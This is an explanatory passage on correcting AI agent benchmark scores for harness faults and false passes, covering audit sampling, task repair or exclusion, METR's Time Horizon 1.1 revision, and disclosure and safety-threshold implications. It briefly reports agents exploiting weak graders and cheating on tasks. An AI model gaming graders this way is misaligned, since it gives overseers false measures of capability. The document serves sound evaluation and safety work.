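Here *s* is the observed score, *q* is the share of failures caused by harness faults, *c* is the chance that one of those failed runs would pass once the fault is fixed, and *e* is the share of passes that are false, for example because the agent exploited a weak grader.

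Suppose an agent passes 420 of 1,000 runs, so *s* = 0.42. The evaluator audits 50 of the 580 failures and attributes 20 to harness faults, so *q* = 0.40. At that rate, harness faults caused about 232 of the failures. After the repairs, the agent passes 70% of the affected tasks (*c* = 0.7), which adds about 162 passes. The evaluator also audits the passes and finds that 5% are false (*e* = 0.05), which removes 21. The corrected total is 420 + 162 − 21 = 561 passes, a score of about 0.56.

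This estimate is much less certain than its three-digit precision implies. With 20 faults among 50 audited failures, the 95% interval for *q* runs from about 0.28 to 0.54. If the evaluator has not rerun the repaired tasks, *c* could be anything from 0 to 1. The table shows the corrected score for different combinations of *q* and *c*, with *e* fixed at 0.05.

| | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.7 | *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
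| *q* = 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| *q* = 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| *q* = 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

If an evaluator knows only that 40% of the failures involved a fault, the corrected score can therefore lie anywhere between 0.40 and 0.63, before allowing for sampling error. Estimating *c* by rerunning the 20 affected runs and *e* by auditing 40 passes gives a combined 95% interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.64.

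Even that interval is too narrow if the audited failures come from a few tasks, because one broken task can produce many of them. The evaluator should spread the sample over as many tasks as possible. Unresolved failures count as the model's failures in the lower estimate and as harness faults in the upper one.

The estimate of *c* can also be too high, because some failed runs pass on a second attempt without any repair. Rerunning the same tasks in the old set-up shows how many do. On the other hand, the formula counts every false pass as a failure, although some of those agents could have solved the task honestly.

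### Which runs to audit

An evaluator who audits only failures leaves out the last term of the formula. In the example, the corrected score would then be 0.58 instead of 0.56, a small difference. But if faults caused only 5% of the failures and 20% of the passes were false, auditing only failures would raise the score from 0.42 to 0.44, while the full correction would lower it to 0.36. Reviewers should receive passes and failures mixed, without the recorded grades.

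A developer who audits only its own model's failures gives that model a false lead over others. Suppose two models each pass 50 of 100 tasks. The first model's developer reviews its 50 failures, finds 10 flawed tasks and removes them for both models. If the second model had passed five of those 10, the first now scores 50 out of 90 (56%) and the second 45 out of 90 (50%). The comparison is biased even though both models are scored on the same tasks, because the developer never looked for flaws in tasks that only the second model failed. A fair audit samples runs from all the models under the same rules, ideally without showing reviewers which model produced each run.

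### Repairing, regrading or excluding tasks

Regrading saved runs is enough when only the grader was wrong, but if the instructions or tools were faulty, they have to be fixed and the agent run again. Excluding the task takes the least work but changes what the test measures. The corrections to CORE-Bench used both regrading and exclusion.

If we exclude failed runs, we assume that they would pass as often as the rest once repaired. If the 1,000 runs in the example were all on different tasks, and we ignore the false passes, removing the 232 affected tasks gives 420 out of 768, or 55%. Repairing them gives 58% if *c* is 0.7, but only 47% if *c* is 0.2. In the second case, exclusion would overstate the model's score by 8 points. The higher τ-Bench Airline average, which leaves out the flawed tasks, has the same weakness.

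Evaluators should exclude a task if nobody can repair it or if it has no defensible answer. They should exclude it for every model and publish the results with and without the excluded tasks.

### METR's revised tests

Repairing a test also means that new scores are no longer comparable with old ones. METR faced this problem with Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, taking the total from 170 to 228. Of the updates, 27 changed the task's definition, 13 changed the estimate of how long a person needs to do the task, and 13 changed both. Only 102 tasks, less than half of the new set, were unchanged. METR made most of the changes and removals because descriptions were confusing, agents could cheat easily, or the scoring had errors, so the old faults could raise scores as well as lower them.

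GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Mixing old and new results can therefore reverse a ranking. On the old tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 had a time horizon of 114 minutes and OpenAI's o3 had one of 94. METR measured o3 again and got 121 minutes but did not remeasure Opus 4.1, so a table of each model's latest figure would put o3 ahead.

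METR made its scores comparable again by retesting 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks. The others were no longer available, would have needed a different scaffold, or were too far behind the leading models to affect the trend.

It had also moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from UK AISI. To separate the two changes, it ran some models on both sets of tasks in both systems. These are the time horizons it found for o3:

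| Software | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |
| Inspect | 78 minutes | 119 minutes |

The new tasks raised o3's result in both systems. Changing the software lowered it on the old tasks and barely affected it on the new ones. The drop was probably not just noise, because o3 and GPT-4o both had significantly higher success rates on the old tasks in Vivaria. METR concludes that these models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, but that most of the overall change came from the tasks and random variation.

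A revision can also change what a test measures. Among models released since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 165 days on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so correcting errors does not fully explain the faster trend.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues recommend numbering each version of a test, attaching that number to every score, and not comparing scores across versions. A developer who wants to continue an old series of scores can follow METR's example and run at least a few old models on the new version.

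### What to disclose

A reader can judge a corrected score only if the report includes the following:

- **The set-up:** the versions of the model, scaffold, tools and test, the model's host and settings, and the limits on time, memory, tokens and attempts.
- **All outcomes:** the numbers of passes, failures, refusals, crashes and timeouts, and how each of them counted.
- **The audit:** how the evaluator chose the runs, who judged them, how often two reviewers agreed, and the number of runs with each verdict, including unresolved ones.
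- **The correction:** the original score next to the corrected one, with *q*, *c*, *e* and their uncertainty.
- **Changes to tasks:** every task that someone repaired, regraded or excluded, with the reason and the results before and after.
- **Treatment of other models:** whether they received the same audit, repairs and tuning.
- **Deliberate faults:** what they were, how many runs they reached, and whether the prompt warned the agent.

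Kirgis and colleagues also want developers to release transcripts with their results by default. Because publishing full transcripts can expose trade secrets or personal data and let future models train on the answers, they suggest removing sensitive details or giving only independent evaluators access. They also propose a public register of the known problems in each test, so that teams don't each have to discover the same broken task.

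### Underestimates and safety thresholds

Some AI developers have safety policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability. Suppose a policy sets that level at a score of 0.50 on a test of dangerous skills. The model in the example scores 0.42, but its corrected score is 0.56. A developer who relied on the uncorrected score could release the model without the safeguards its own policy requires.

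For this decision, the upper end of the estimate matters most. If *c* is unknown, the corrected score could be as high as 0.63, or 0.71 with the highest plausible *q*, so the developer cannot claim that the model is below the threshold. The range can be wide. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. If a policy set a threshold at eight hours (480 minutes), the estimate alone would not show that the model was below it. A company that wants to rely on an agent for daily work should look at the lower end instead.

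A safety test should also use the interface and scaffold the model does best with, since people who misuse a model can choose their own tools and repair the ones that fail. A low score with deliberately broken tools is therefore no evidence that a model is safe, and neither is a low score on a small budget. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests in which agents kept getting better at cyberattacks as their token budgets grew by orders of magnitude. A failure that counts as a model limit at one budget may disappear at ten times that budget, so a developer should test with at least as large a budget as a determined attacker could have.
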